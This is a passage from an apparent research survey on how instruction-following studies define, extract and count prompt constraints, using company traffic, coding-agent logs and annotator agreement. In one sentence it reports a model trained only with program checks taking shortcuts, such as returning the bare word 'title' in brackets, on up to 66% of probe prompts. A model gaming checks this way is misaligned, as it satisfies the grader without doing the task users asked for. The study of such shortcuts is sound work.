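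Precision and recall for the components are averages that weight all six equally. Examples are one of the six and are rare, so perhaps only a few of the 100 prompts contained one, and a couple of mistakes on them could lower the average noticeably. If precision were 0.80 for the other five components and 0.32 for examples, the average would be the reported 0.72. The paper doesn't report precision separately for instructions, the component closest to a constraint, so it could be well above or below 0.72.

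## Company traffic and coding sessions: constraints with programs and source quotes

Most of the studies so far use open-ended chat logs, and RealInstruct and WildIFEval drop requests about code. Three studies from 2026 use other records. One uses requests that a company's own software sends to a language model, and the other two use sessions between developers and coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands.

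### A company's own IFEval

The Russian company T-Tech runs a language model that serves more than 200 internal applications. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained the model and built tests from the company's traffic. One test is an in-house version of IFEval, a set of prompts with constraints that a program can check. The team built its own because the public tests use synthetic, mostly English prompts that differ a lot from the company's traffic.

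Applications have a practical reason to set constraints, because a program that reads the model's answer requires a particular format. This is often JSON, which stores data as named fields. More than half of T-Tech's requests ask the model to classify something, and many of the constraints in the test specify which fields the JSON must have, what type and range of values each field allows, and whether anything may appear outside the JSON. The paper doesn't report how many constraints concern JSON. In RealInstruct, formatting of every kind made up only 3.7% of constraints.

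To find the constraints, a language model reads each sampled query and lists candidates. The team then applies the filters of AutoIF, a method that Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, developed to produce training data. AutoIF starts from handwritten constraints and has a model invent variations. Tsymboi and colleagues take the constraints from real queries instead, but leave the filters unchanged:

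1. A model writes several Python functions that check an answer against the constraint, along with test cases, which are sample answers with the expected verdict. Functions that don't run drop out.
2. Each test case must get the expected verdict from more than half of the functions.
3. Each function must give the expected verdict on more than half of the test cases.
4. At least one function and one test case must survive.
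5. A model translates the function back into a plain-language constraint, and a second model compares it with the original. If the two contradict each other, the constraint drops out.

These filters catch many errors, but a function can pass them while checking only part of a constraint. Suppose a user asks for JSON with a name, a date and an amount, but the function checks only whether the answer is valid JSON. The test cases are a complete JSON record, a plain sentence and a JSON record without the amount. The function misjudges only the third, so it passes with 67% accuracy. Its back-translation, "answer in JSON", also passes because it doesn't contradict the original.

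Tsymboi and colleagues note that a simple rule in English can have many valid forms in Russian, because Russian words change their endings. A function that checks for only one form of a banned word would miss the others, and if the model that wrote the function also wrote its test cases, the tests might omit those forms too.

The filters also don't check whether the query contained the constraint, only whether a program matches it. AutoIF didn't need to check the query because its constraints were invented. Here, if the extracting model made up a 100-word limit, the limit would probably pass the filters. According to the paper's ethics statement, annotators validated and corrected the "task-specific verification procedures", but the paper gives no error rate for the extraction.

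### Why 33% is a yield

About 33% of the sampled queries passed the filters, which gave the team 1,000 prompts with about 1,800 checking programs. The team must have started with roughly 3,000 queries. The 33% is the share of queries that the team could turn into test items, not the share that contain constraints.

The difference matters because a query can fail for several reasons. The examples below are invented.

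| Query | Why it might fail | Does it contain a constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| "Which department should handle this complaint?" | There is nothing to extract | No |
| "Answer this customer in a warm tone" | No simple program can check the tone | Yes |
| "Summarise the call without any form of the word 'refund'" | The functions and test cases disagree about word forms | Yes |
| "Give the reason in one sentence" | The extracting model overlooks the limit | Yes |

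Another part of the project gives a rough idea of how many checkable constraints the filters can lose. To produce training data, the team had a model write constraints that a program could check. After removing duplicates, they had 72,000, of which only 43,000 (about 60%) passed a stricter version of the filters. If the filters also lost 40% of the checkable constraints in T-Tech queries, and no query had more than one, a yield of 33% would mean that 55% of queries contain a checkable constraint. This is only an illustration, since the in-house test used looser thresholds and a query with several constraints may have more chances to pass.

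The 55% would still leave out constraints that no program can check, which seem to be common in this traffic. The team had annotators name the main failure in each of 2,500 responses. In 21.0%, the model broke a rule about format or length, and in another 16.9% it broke some other instruction, such as one about tone, a role or forbidden words. These are shares of failures rather than of requests, but the model could break these instructions only because the applications gave them.

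It's also unclear which queries the 33% describes. Most of T-Tech's traffic comes from a small set of templates, which the applications fill with a customer's message or other text. For another of its tests, the team sampled from each template in proportion to the square root of its frequency. If one template accounted for 10,000 requests and another for 100, the first would make up 99% of the traffic but only 91% of the sample. The paper doesn't specify whether the in-house IFEval used the same method. If it did, the sample would need reweighting to give the prevalence in the company's traffic, even with a perfect detector.

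The ratio of 1,800 programs to 1,000 prompts doesn't mean that prompts average 1.8 constraints, because AutoIF can keep several functions for the same constraint and the paper doesn't say whether the team kept only one. The total also excludes constraints that failed the filters.

### Coding constraints with a source quote

The two coding studies draw on the same log. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who install Entire.io's recording tool and publish the transcripts with their code. By September 2026 the log held almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts, or about 13 prompts per session. The developers are early adopters who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own code repository.

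Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used this log to study what information coding agents lose. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches the limit, the software has the model summarize the session and continue from the summary, a step known as compaction. A constraint that the summary omits may be lost for the rest of the session. To measure this loss, the team first needed a list of the constraints in force just before compaction.

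They sampled 44 sessions with at least one compaction and gave Claude Sonnet 5 the conversation up to that point. A constraint had to meet four conditions. The examples here are also invented.

| Condition | Example of something to leave out |
|---|---|
| The human user stated it explicitly | The agent suggests adding tests and the user doesn't reply |
| It is specific enough to follow or violate | "Make the page nicer" |
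| It applies to the current task, or the user stated it as a general rule | A file name for an unrelated script that is already finished |
| The user has not withdrawn or replaced it, and it is still relevant | "Use tabs", if the user later switches to spaces |

The prompt also tells Claude to record the main task in a separate field and not to repeat it as a constraint. Claude has to split compound instructions and leave out requests that the agent has already carried out in full, such as "open this file". For every constraint, it must quote the user's exact words and give the message number.

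Requiring a source quote for each constraint makes invented constraints easy to catch, because a program can search the numbered message for the quoted words. This check would have caught the unrequested Arabic text in WildChecklists. But the search only confirms that the words are in the message, and someone still has to decide whether they express a demand. For example, RealInstruct lists project facts as constraints on a grant proposal summary, and those facts would be easy to quote even though they aren't demands.

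Source quotes also can't show which constraints the model missed. The prompt instructs Claude to "favor precision over quantity", which allows some omissions in order to reduce false constraints.

### About six constraints per session

Claude found 269 constraints in the 44 sessions, an average of about 6.1 per session. The paper doesn't report how the constraints were distributed across sessions, so some sessions may have had none and others twenty.

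This figure is per session, so comparing it with RealInstruct's 3.5 constraints per prompt would be misleading. If the 44 sessions were of average length, 6.1 constraints would mean about one for every two prompts. The real ratio is probably lower, since only long sessions need compaction. The list also leaves out constraints that had expired by compaction, so users would have stated more over the whole session.

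Feature requirements, such as a warning the program should show under a certain condition, are the largest category, with 35.7% of the constraints. They describe what to build, so some readers would consider them part of the task rather than constraints. Without them, 173 constraints remain, or 3.9 per session.

Another 14.5% are process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases. They fall outside the usual definition of a constraint as a condition on the output, because they govern how the agent works. It is harder to justify leaving them out in coding sessions, where an agent acts on a developer's files before it gives an answer. The summaries dropped 35.9% of process instructions, among the highest rates for any type of constraint, but only 6.2% of feature requirements.

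The paper doesn't make clear how thoroughly a person checked the 269 constraints. A figure caption calls them "validated", and the prompt for the model that judged the summaries describes them as validated by a human. But the paper doesn't report who did this or how many candidates they rejected. It gives 269 as both the number extracted and the number validated, so either the reviewer rejected nothing or the first number already reflects the review. The agreement it reports is on whether summaries kept the constraints, not on whether the constraints were valid.

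### Who wrote the request

A quote from a user's message is good evidence of what the user asked for only if the user wrote the message. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) found that the user often did not. To compare developers' real requests with the formal problem descriptions in SWE-bench, a family of coding tests based on reports from the code-hosting site GitHub, they took the first request of each session in an earlier copy of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions. They kept the 1,589 requests that asked for new code or for help with a bug, then removed 871 of them, or 55%.

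| Reason for removal | Requests | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| A model generated the text | 542 | Claude Code's plan mode (523) |
| A tool inserted text | 273 | Conductor, an app for running coding agents (221) |
| Other | 56 | Templates of unknown origin, bare links and commands |

In plan mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code writes a plan before it changes any code. The log can then contain the plan where the user's message should be. The plan is likely to include many conditions, such as which files to leave alone and which tests must pass. A classifier would count all of these as the user's constraints, even if the user had typed only "fix the login page".

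The effect on prevalence could be large. Suppose 30% of the 718 remaining requests contain a constraint, compared with 90% of the 871 that Kim and colleagues removed. A study of all 1,589 would then report 63%, more than twice the share among requests that users wrote themselves. The mix of constraint types would change too. If Conductor added the same instruction to each of the 221 requests, that instruction would appear in 14% of the set because the app's developers chose to include it.

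The source quotes in Salle and colleagues' study don't prevent this, because Claude could quote a plan that was logged as the human's text. They don't mention removing such text. Baumann and colleagues removed system messages and several other kinds of automatic text before grouping prompts by topic, but their list doesn't include plans.

Deleting every doubtful request may also discard real constraints. A user who approves a plan presumably wants the agent to follow it, and the plan may repeat conditions that the user typed earlier. Text added by a tool may surround a request in the user's own words. Developers may have written some of the templates of unknown origin, and a template is a convenient place to keep standing rules. The 718 requests are therefore better evidence of how developers phrase a request than of everything they require from an agent.

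The 55% shouldn't be applied to all of SWE-chat either, because it covers only opening requests of two kinds, and plans may be more common at the start of a session than later on. Authorship is also unclear in T-Tech's traffic, where a developer may write a template once and an application may then send it thousands of times.

### What the remaining 718 requests contained

Of the 718 requests, 427 report a bug and 291 ask for a feature. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark which kinds of information each one included.

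| Information | Bug fixes | Feature requests |
|---|---|---|
| The problem or the requested feature | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Desired behavior | 5.4% | Not used |
| Steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | Not used |
| Software environment | 3.3% | Not used |
| Motivation | Not used | 8.9% |
| Additional information, such as links or dates | 26.9% | 29.6% |

Of the requests, 64.2% contain only the problem or the requested feature, and 88% contain it with or without additional information. The tone is casual in 86.8% of requests, and about half contain a command.

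None of this gives the share of requests with constraints, because the scheme has no category for constraints. In "fix the crash without changing the database", the phrase "without changing the database" would probably count as part of the problem or as additional information. A request that contains "only the problem" can therefore include several constraints. The SWE-chat requests in the study average 1,427 characters, which is long enough for several constraints, although pasted error messages may account for much of that length.

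Developers may also state many of their constraints later in the session. Baumann and colleagues found that users of Claude Code correct the agent's work, reject it or report that it failed after about 46% of prompts. A correction such as "keep the old field names" sets a new constraint. Such corrections may partly explain why Salle and colleagues find six constraints per session when opening requests can seem to contain so few, though their sample includes only sessions long enough to need compaction.

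## Where a constraint ends and ordinary content begins

Each study so far applied its own definition to its own prompts, so two counts could differ because of the definitions or the prompts. Applying several definitions to the same prompt isolates the effect of the definition. The prompt below is a constructed example, not one from a log.

> I run a bakery in Leeds. Write a funny Instagram post about our new rye loaf for people who have never tried rye. Under 80 words, no hashtags, and mention that we open at 7.

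Two training projects define constraints differently from IFEval, SEQUOR, RealInstruct and ReCCRE. *ULTRAIF* (An, Sheng et al., 2025) used a language model to separate ShareGPT prompts into a basic query and a list of constraints, then used the result to train a second model that makes simple requests more demanding. *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu et al., 2025) trained a judge that checks an answer against a whole list of constraints at once, and another model that writes the list.

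| Rule | Likely count | What counts | Other possible counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: a simple program can check it | 2 | Under 80 words; no hashtags | 3, with a search for "7" |
| SEQUOR, Canaverde and colleagues: language, style, format or number | 3 | Funny; under 80 words; no hashtags | 4, if the audience is a matter of style |
| RealInstruct, Ferraz and colleagues: conditions beyond task and context | 5 | Funny; audience; under 80 words; no hashtags; opening time | 6 or 7, with the type of text and the perspective |
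| UltraIF, An and colleagues: smallest requirement on the task | 6 | Funny; audience; under 80 words; no hashtags; opening time; rye loaf | 5 without the topic, 7 with "Instagram post" |
| IF-CRITIC, Wen and colleagues: all instructional content | 4 | The whole second sentence; under 80 words; no hashtags; opening time | 6, if tone and audience are separate |
| ReCCRE: no label for constraints | None | Nothing | None |

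IFEval covers constraints that a program can check. A program can count words and look for hashtags, but it can't reliably check for a seven o'clock opening time by searching for "7". That search would accept "7 reasons to try rye" and reject "doors open at seven".

Under SEQUOR's categories, humour is a matter of style, 80 words is a number limit, and a ban on hashtags is probably a format specification. The opening time is content, which Canaverde and colleagues leave out. If InFoBench's content category were added back, the opening time would count as a constraint, and perhaps the rye loaf would too. The audience is harder to classify. SEQUOR lists explaining something as if to a child as a style rule, but people who have never tried rye also need to hear what it tastes like, which is content.

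These are counts at the extraction stage. The ban on hashtags would probably not reach SEQUOR's final pool, because the team removed constraints that models meet by default, and answers to everyday questions seldom contain hashtags. The same ban would matter much more for an Instagram post, where hashtags are common.

**RealInstruct.** Ferraz and colleagues illustrate constraints with a social media post "in a funny tone" with no hashtag, so those two conditions clearly count. Their guideline for auditors also lists length, required content, target audience, type of text (such as an essay or a social media post) and perspective. Read literally, the guideline would make "Instagram post" a sixth constraint and the bakery's point of view a seventh. The worked examples suggest a count of five, because they treat the type of text as part of the task, as in "Write a blog post about toasters."

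UltraIF's decomposition prompt gives "write a poem about London" as an example of a content constraint, so "about our new rye loaf" should count too. But the prompt also requires that constraints not overlap with the basic query. If the basic query is a post about the rye loaf, the topic doesn't count as a constraint. The paper's example favours a shorter basic query. For a request for ten Chinese books in Shakespeare's tone, An and colleagues count both "ten books" and "Chinese books" as constraints, leaving only a request for books as the basic query.

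The same prompt tells the model to report no constraints if the query "is not a question". Taken literally, that would give the bakery prompt, which is a command, a count of zero. The model presumably did not follow this instruction, because many of the paper's examples are also commands.

IF-CRITIC (Wen and colleagues) has the broadest definition of a constraint. It includes the basic task and excludes only auxiliary material such as background, pasted text and examples. Yet it may give a lower count than RealInstruct's definition, because every constraint has to be a verbatim excerpt that makes sense on its own, and "funny" does not. A model that follows this rule would copy out the whole second sentence, with its task, tone, topic and audience, as one constraint. Another rule in IF-CRITIC's prompt forbids merging constraints that are relatively independent, which would favour splitting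 that sentence.

**ReCCRE.** The first sentence would be context and most of the rest would be request.

The bakery prompt has at least one constraint under every rule except ReCCRE's, so choosing among those rules affects only the count. With a shorter prompt, the choice can also affect whether any constraint is detected. "Write an Instagram post about our new rye loaf" has no constraints under IFEval's rule and probably none under SEQUOR's, but at least one under IF-CRITIC's. Under RealInstruct's and UltraIF's rules, the result depends on whether the type of text or the topic counts as a constraint.

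### Topic, audience and role

In a request for a post, "about our new rye loaf" and "mention that we open at 7" both specify content. One way to tell whether such a condition is a constraint or part of the task is to ask whether an answer could do the task and still break the condition. A post about the loaf that leaves out the opening time still does the task, so the opening time is a constraint. A post about sourdough does not, so the loaf is part of the task.

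The test works only if everyone describes the task in the same way. If the task is just "write an Instagram post", the sourdough post completes the task but breaks a condition. Similarly, a list of French books could be a flawed answer to the request for Chinese books, or an answer to a different request.

An and colleagues have their model write out, for each constraint, what the query would be without it. This doesn't separate constraints from ordinary content either, because the baker's request is still coherent when the rye loaf is removed, and so is a request for a poem when London is removed.

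*StructFlowBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a test of instruction following over several turns, avoids this distinction by counting the topic itself as a constraint. Its content constraints require an answer to stay on topic and within the specified scope, so almost any request that names a subject has a constraint.

The intended audience can also be treated as either a constraint or part of the task. For an essay about Taiwan, RealInstruct lists the audience, history students, as a constraint, but for a brochure about anger, it includes the audience, parents and children, in the task. According to the guideline for auditors, the benchmark won't evaluate anything outside the list of constraints, so a brochure that only adults could understand might lose no points.

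Roles are similar, and RealInstruct puts some in the task and others in the list of constraints. *SysBench* (2024) tests whether models follow system messages, which are instructions set at the start of a session that should apply throughout. It counts both role and background as types of constraint. That makes sense for a system message, where a role is a standing rule. In a single request, a role may just be another way to ask for a certain tone or expertise.

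The baker's use of "our" and "we" suggests that the post should be written from the bakery's perspective. Li and colleagues call a requirement to answer from a specific identity or context a situation constraint. It is unclear whether this prompt contains one, because the baker neither assigns the model a role nor explicitly asks for that perspective.

### Questions, facts and hedged wishes

RealInstruct turns the eleven questions about toasters into eight constraints. SEQUOR's categories would give none, because every question concerns content. IF-CRITIC's rules could give twelve, one for each question and one for the blog post.

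RealInstruct's choice to treat the blog post as the task and the eleven questions as constraints is deliberate, since "make sure to answer these questions" is one of the cue phrases in its classifier prompt. But it would be just as natural to treat the questions as the task and the blog post format as the constraint.

Facts about the user are harder to classify because some of them limit what a good answer can be. Suppose a user writes, "My son is allergic to nuts. Suggest a birthday cake." The user states no condition on the answer, but suggesting a walnut cake would be a serious failure. IF-CRITIC's definition excludes background, so it could miss the most important requirement in the prompt. But counting every such fact would also include the bakery's location in Leeds, which matters only if the post gets it wrong.

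RealInstruct lists the facts about the grant project as constraints, but it doesn't treat all such facts alike. When a user wants ideas for a couple's week in Hawaii, the trip's length appears only in the task, while the couple appears in both the task and a constraint. The guideline allows such repetition. Wen and colleagues forbid repeats within their list of constraints, so each part of the prompt appears in at most one.

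When a user hedges a wish, it's unclear whether it counts as a constraint. In one of RealInstruct's worked examples, a user wants a rap about AI and adds, "It would be cool if there's a chorus very catchy". The decomposition keeps the hedge in its wording, "The song may have a very catchy chorus". A judge can't do much with that item, because a rap with no chorus would still satisfy it. Dropping the "may" would make the item easier to judge but turn a suggestion into a demand, while leaving the item out would ignore something the user asked for.

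This example appears in both the prompt for GPT-4 and the guideline for the auditors, so it presumably influenced how both treated similar wishes.

### Splitting compound items

Even people who agree on which words express constraints can disagree about how many there are. The instructions they work from differ too:

- Li and colleagues ask for as many atomic constraints as possible.
- An and colleagues define a constraint as the smallest unit of restriction or requirement.
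- Wen and colleagues also want atomic constraints, but neither too fine nor too coarse.
- Ferraz and colleagues tell auditors to split a constraint if its parts are unrelated, and otherwise to use common sense.

Under RealInstruct's rule, the judge doesn't have to decide how to score an answer that meets only one of two unrelated demands in the same item. But the rule can be applied inconsistently. When a user wants interview questions that focus on critical thinking, problem-solving and knowledge of the field, the decomposition lists three constraints. When another wants an email with "high complexity and burstiness", it lists only one, though complexity and burstiness (variation in sentence length and structure) are no more closely related than critical thinking and knowledge.

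In the bakery prompt, the last sentence splits easily at the commas. It is less clear whether to split "Mention that we open at 7". It could be one constraint, or it could be two, one to give an opening time and one to get it right. A post that says "open from 8" would fail the single constraint but meet one of the two.

Some conditions lose their meaning when split. Wen and colleagues give the example of bolding all adjectives that express feelings. "Use bold" and "use adjectives that express feelings" are both easy to check, but an answer could meet both and still bold the wrong words.

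Conditional demands are awkward for a different reason. In another of their examples, two characters eat out and then plan to see a film, which should be a kung fu film if the restaurant is Chinese and an animated one if it serves sushi. Only one of these conditions can apply to a given answer, so if a decomposer turns them into two constraints, it also needs a verdict for the one that doesn't apply. A "yes" would raise the share of constraints met even though the model did nothing to meet that one, and a "no" would penalise the model for not following an instruction that didn't apply.

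### Explicit, hard and verifiable

Studies often treat three questions about a condition as one: whether the user stated it, how firmly it applies, and how someone can check it. For example, *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains models on instructions with automatic checks, and first has a model label each constraint as hard or soft. A hard constraint is an explicit requirement that a program can check with a clear yes or no, such as a length of exactly 100 words. A soft constraint is open to interpretation and takes judgement, such as an emotional tone.

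These labels leave gaps, as the bakery prompt shows:

| Condition | Did the baker state it? | Label under IFDecorator's definitions | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 words | Yes | Hard | A program |
| Funny | Yes | Soft | A person or model |
| Mention that we open at 7 | Yes | Unclear | A person or model; a program only roughly |
| Written in English | No | Unclear | A program |
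| Speaks for the bakery | No | Probably soft | A person or model |

Whether the post gives the opening time is a clear yes/no question, but checking it reliably requires reading the post. A program can detect whether the text is in English, but the baker never asked for English, so that isn't an explicit requirement.

Wen and colleagues use "hard" differently. They note that code alone can't reliably verify most of the hard constraints in their training data. One example is a request for ten titles of at most eight words each. Counting words is simple, but a program first has to find the titles in the answer. A condition can therefore be objective, and even numerical, without a simple program being able to verify it.

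Guo and colleagues' labels "hard" and "soft" don't reflect how strongly the user insists on a requirement, as "hard" does in everyday use. Their definition makes the word limit in "It would be nice to stay under 80 words" a hard constraint, even though the baker would accept 90, and the request for humor in "It absolutely has to be funny" a soft one. Their paper also uses "hard" for instructions that models often fail, and reports a "Hard Satisfaction Rate", the share of instructions for which an answer meets every constraint.

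"Implicit" is ambiguous too. Guo and colleagues say their decomposition step finds implicit constraints within instructions, but they ask for explicit rules in the prompt for that step. They seem to mean conditions the user stated within a sentence rather than in a list. "Funny" would be implicit in this sense. In RubricBench, implicit requirements are ones the user didn't state at all.

### Broad or narrow

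The main argument for a broad definition is that users care most about content. The baker can cut a few words from a post that runs to 85, but a post about the wrong loaf is useless. A definition that covers the word limit but not the content would leave out what the baker most wants.

The available counts seem to support this, but only weakly. In RealInstruct, constraints to include something, add details, focus on a topic, or provide references or examples make up 363 of the 1,055 constraints (34%). In StructFlowBench, content is the largest of the eight types that apply within a turn, with 505 of 1,311 constraints (39%). But GPT-4o wrote StructFlowBench's conversations, so they aren't evidence of what users want. RealInstruct's prompts do come from users, but its share of content constraints is high partly because it defines so many details as constraints. Both counts also measure how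 often content constraints appear rather than how important they are.

Content can matter without being a constraint. A benchmark can check whether the post is about the rye loaf and record the result under the task. Calling the topic a constraint adds nothing to the evaluation and makes counts harder to interpret. Under Wen and colleagues' definition, the basic task counts as a constraint, so even "What is the capital of France?" has one. This works for a judge, which needs a complete list of things to check. But a survey using this definition would find constraints in almost every prompt, and its counts would mostly reflect how detailed the prompts are.

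A narrow definition is useful because people can apply it consistently. For example, two researchers who run the same word counter on the same answer get the same result. SEQUOR's categories are less exact, but they avoid most arguments about whether something is a topic or a required detail because they leave out content.

Broader definitions can also be applied consistently. Wen and colleagues inspected 1,000 outputs of their list-writing model by hand and judged 97.5% of the lists entirely correct. A definition that includes the task may be easier to apply in one respect, because nobody has to separate the task from the constraints. But the 97.5% figure shows only that the inspectors accepted most of the model's lists, not that two people would write the same list.

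Narrow definitions also have unclear boundaries. Someone still has to decide whether a ban on hashtags concerns format or content, and whether a search for "7" is enough to make the opening time verifiable. The set of verifiable constraints also grows as people write better checking programs, even if users' prompts stay the same.

An answer can also pass every program check and still be worthless. "We open at 7." has fewer than 80 words, no hashtags and the right time, but it isn't a funny post about a loaf. Guo and colleagues describe a user who asks for a blog title in double angle brackets and a model that returns just the word "title" in brackets. When they trained a small model with program checks alone, it took shortcuts like this on up to 66% of the prompts they had designed to detect them. Program checks can reliably count word limits and banned symbols, but a study that counts only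 those would find two constraints in the baker's message and miss the humour, the audience and probably the opening time, all of which the baker explicitly asked for.

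## How well annotators and models agree

Two people who accept the same definition of a constraint can still apply it differently. Published figures on how often this happens cover three different judgments: whether a prompt contains a constraint, which constraints it contains, and whether an answer met them. Counting constraints in a log depends on the first two.

### Agreement figures by question

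There are few figures on the first question. WildIFEval reports one but doesn't specify the sample. The WildStories figure covers six components of a story prompt, and only one, instructions to the model, resembles constraints.

Researchers mostly compare a model's list of constraints with a reference list, or ask people to check items on a list. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) measures how many side constraints (conditions that accompany the main request) an extractor retains from WildChat and two other datasets. For *CIFE* (2025), a test of constraint following in code, annotators scored whether individual constraints were atomic, relevant and objective. *Mind the Gap* (Gui, 2026) studies constraints that an image-editing request leaves unstated. For example, changing "50% OFF" on a poster to "30% OFF" may mean the price has to change too. An independent verifier checked whether 156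 constraints from the study's reference annotations were real.

The third question has attracted more work. Ferraz and colleagues built EvalJudge from RealInstruct to test which models can judge whether an answer satisfies a constraint. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests newer judges in a similar way. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) and *RECAST* (2025) compare a model's verdicts with those of human experts. *ATLAS-Bench* (Zhang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for recommendations of places such as restaurants.

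| Question | Study | Sample | Who was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any constraint? | WildIFEval | Unspecified | Model filter and people | 75.8% agreement |
| Any constraint? | WildStories (six components) | 100 story prompts | Two annotators | Alpha 0.809 |
| Which constraints? | Ferraz and colleagues, RealInstruct | 302 lists | GPT-4 and the authors who checked it | 57.6% left unchanged |
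| Which constraints? | Zhang and colleagues, RubricBench | 1,147 prompts | Five automatic methods and human lists | 26% to 54% of human items found |
| Which constraints? | *Lost in Context Compaction* | WildChat conversations | Extractor and side constraints | 82.7% to 95.3% retained, by type |
| Which constraints? | Gui | 156 listed constraints | Verifier and original annotation | 90.4% accepted as real |
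| Which constraints? (quality only) | *CIFE* | Random subset of constraints | Annotators; model and annotators | 0.86; 0.84 |
| Did the answer meet them? | Ferraz and colleagues, EvalJudge | 982 constraints | Two crowdworker sets and the authors | Alpha 0.61 |
| Did the answer meet them? | EvalJudge | 982 constraints | The two crowdworker sets | Kappa 0.44 |
| Did the answer meet them? | EvalJudge | 982 constraints | GPT-4-Turbo and the human majority | Kappa 0.50 |
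| Did the answer meet them? | Lee and colleagues | A tenth of 141 answers | Three annotators | Fleiss' kappa 0.877 |
| Did the answer meet them? | *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* | 250 answers | Two experts; model and experts | 0.94; 0.82 |
| Did the answer meet them? | *RECAST* | Constraints from a pool of 355,751 | Model and experts | 90.1% agreement |
| Did the answer meet them? | ATLAS-Bench | 201 recommended places | Model and experts | 93.0% agreement, kappa 0.891 |
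| Did the answer meet them? | Gui (did it identify them?) | 3,104 decisions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o | 91.0% agreement, kappa 0.456 |

Seven of these figures are alphas or kappas, and all seven except the one from WildStories concern the third question. Studies of the second question are fairly common, but they report how many items a model found or how many lists people corrected, rather than whether two people would write the same list.

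### EvalJudge and MCJudgeBench

EvalJudge contains 982 constraints from 294 RealInstruct prompts, along with answers to those prompts from two small models, Mistral and Vicuna. Two groups of crowdworkers judged whether the answer satisfied each constraint, and Ferraz and colleagues added a third set of labels. Alpha for the three sets is 0.61, and kappa for the two crowdworker sets is only 0.44. They explain that the task can be subjective, and that it can be ambiguous when a constraint has several parts.

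The authors reviewed a constraint again if the crowdworkers, GPT-4 and the best version of GPT-4-Turbo disagreed about it, which happened for 28.3% of constraints, or about 278. They treat their final labels, called "Expert", as the correct answers. The alpha of 0.61 apparently uses these labels too. If so, the Expert labels aren't fully independent of the others, because the authors used disagreement among the other labels to choose which of their own to reconsider. They didn't review a constraint again if the crowdworkers and both models had misjudged it in the same way.

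GPT-4-Turbo did best among the models when it judged one constraint at a time and wrote out its reasoning first. Its agreement with the Expert labels was 0.58, close to the 0.60 of the weaker crowdworker set. Most of the open models did little better than a judge that approves everything. When Vicuna gave verdicts without reasoning, its F1 score for unmet constraints was 1.4%, compared with 65.5% for GPT-4-Turbo. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

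The paper's kappa column probably reports Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. A judge that calls every constraint satisfied has a Cohen's kappa of exactly 0, because its observed agreement equals chance agreement. The paper gives −0.09 for such a judge and −0.70 for one that calls every constraint unmet. Both values fit Scott's pi, which estimates chance agreement from the pooled labels of both annotators. The two coefficients are close if both annotators say "satisfied" about equally often, but Scott's pi gives a lenient judge a lower score.

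Lee and colleagues report much higher agreement for MCJudgeBench. Their three annotators labeled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no", and reached 0.877 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The share of satisfied constraints is similar in the two datasets, 81% in EvalJudge and 85% in MCJudgeBench. If the annotators' labels matched these shares, the coefficients would correspond to raw agreement of about 83% between the EvalJudge crowdworkers and 97% in MCJudgeBench.

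But the MCJudgeBench figure comes from a tenth of the dataset, or about 14 answers and 65 constraints. Perhaps ten of those constraints were not a clear "yes", and one more disagreement between two annotators would lower their kappa by about 0.06. MCJudgeBench's constraints may also be easier to judge than EvalJudge's, which come from user prompts and include demands like keeping an email "as brief as possible". Lee and colleagues took theirs from InFoBench and ComplexBench, which already list the constraints for each instruction.

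### Agreement on a shared list

In all of these comparisons, everyone checks the answer against the same list of constraints. When a WildIFEval user asked for 50 photo descriptions of more than 150 words each, GPT-4o left the minimum length off the list. Annotators could agree perfectly about the remaining constraints even if every description had only 20 words. They could also agree about a constraint the user never stated, since they don't check the list itself.

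A poorly constructed list of constraints can lower agreement, because one annotator may accept an answer that meets half of a compound constraint while another rejects it. Low agreement can therefore be a sign that the prompt was badly split into constraints. High agreement shows that the listed items are easy to judge, but the list may still omit constraints or include some that didn't come from the user.

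In *TRUEBench* (2025), annotators decomposed 1,329 prompts into criteria and compared their own verdicts on answers with a model's. If the verdicts differed, annotators were instructed to clarify the criteria, add missing ones, including implicit constraints, or relax and remove overly strict ones. This should make the automatic test more accurate, but the resulting agreement is partly due to the editing. The final number of criteria also depends on what the model misjudged, so it isn't a count of what users asked for.

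### Matching two lists

To compare two lists, someone first has to match their items. Suppose Ana and Ben each list the constraints in the bakery prompt:

| Ana | Ben | One-to-one match |
|---|---|---|
| Funny | Funny and suitable for people new to rye | Partial |
| Suitable for people new to rye | | None |
| Under 80 words | Under 80 words, with no hashtags | Partial |
| No hashtags | | None |
| Mention that the bakery opens at 7 | Give the opening time, 7 o'clock | Full |
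| | About the new rye loaf | None |

Let $w$ be the sum of the match scores, and let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the lengths of the two lists. If Ana's list is the reference, Ben's precision is $w/n_B$ and his recall is $w/n_A$, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2w}{n_A+n_B}$$

The result is the same if Ben's list is the reference, which is convenient when neither list is known to be right.

*Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025), which evaluates constraints in mathematical optimization problems, marks each constraint correct or incorrect. If only the full match counts, $w$ is 1 and F1 is 2/9, or 0.22. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), which compares lists of constraints missing from a specification, gives half credit for partial matches. With half credit, $w$ is 2 and F1 is 0.44.

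*ScopeIF* (2026) checks extracted lists using criteria that allow several constraints to share one item, or one constraint to be split across several items. If Ana's and Ben's lists are compared in the same way, Ben's list covers all five of Ana's items, and Ana's covers three of Ben's four. Recall is then 1, precision is 0.75 and F1 is 0.86. The same two lists can therefore score 0.22, 0.44 or 0.86, although Ana and Ben disagree only about whether the topic is a constraint.

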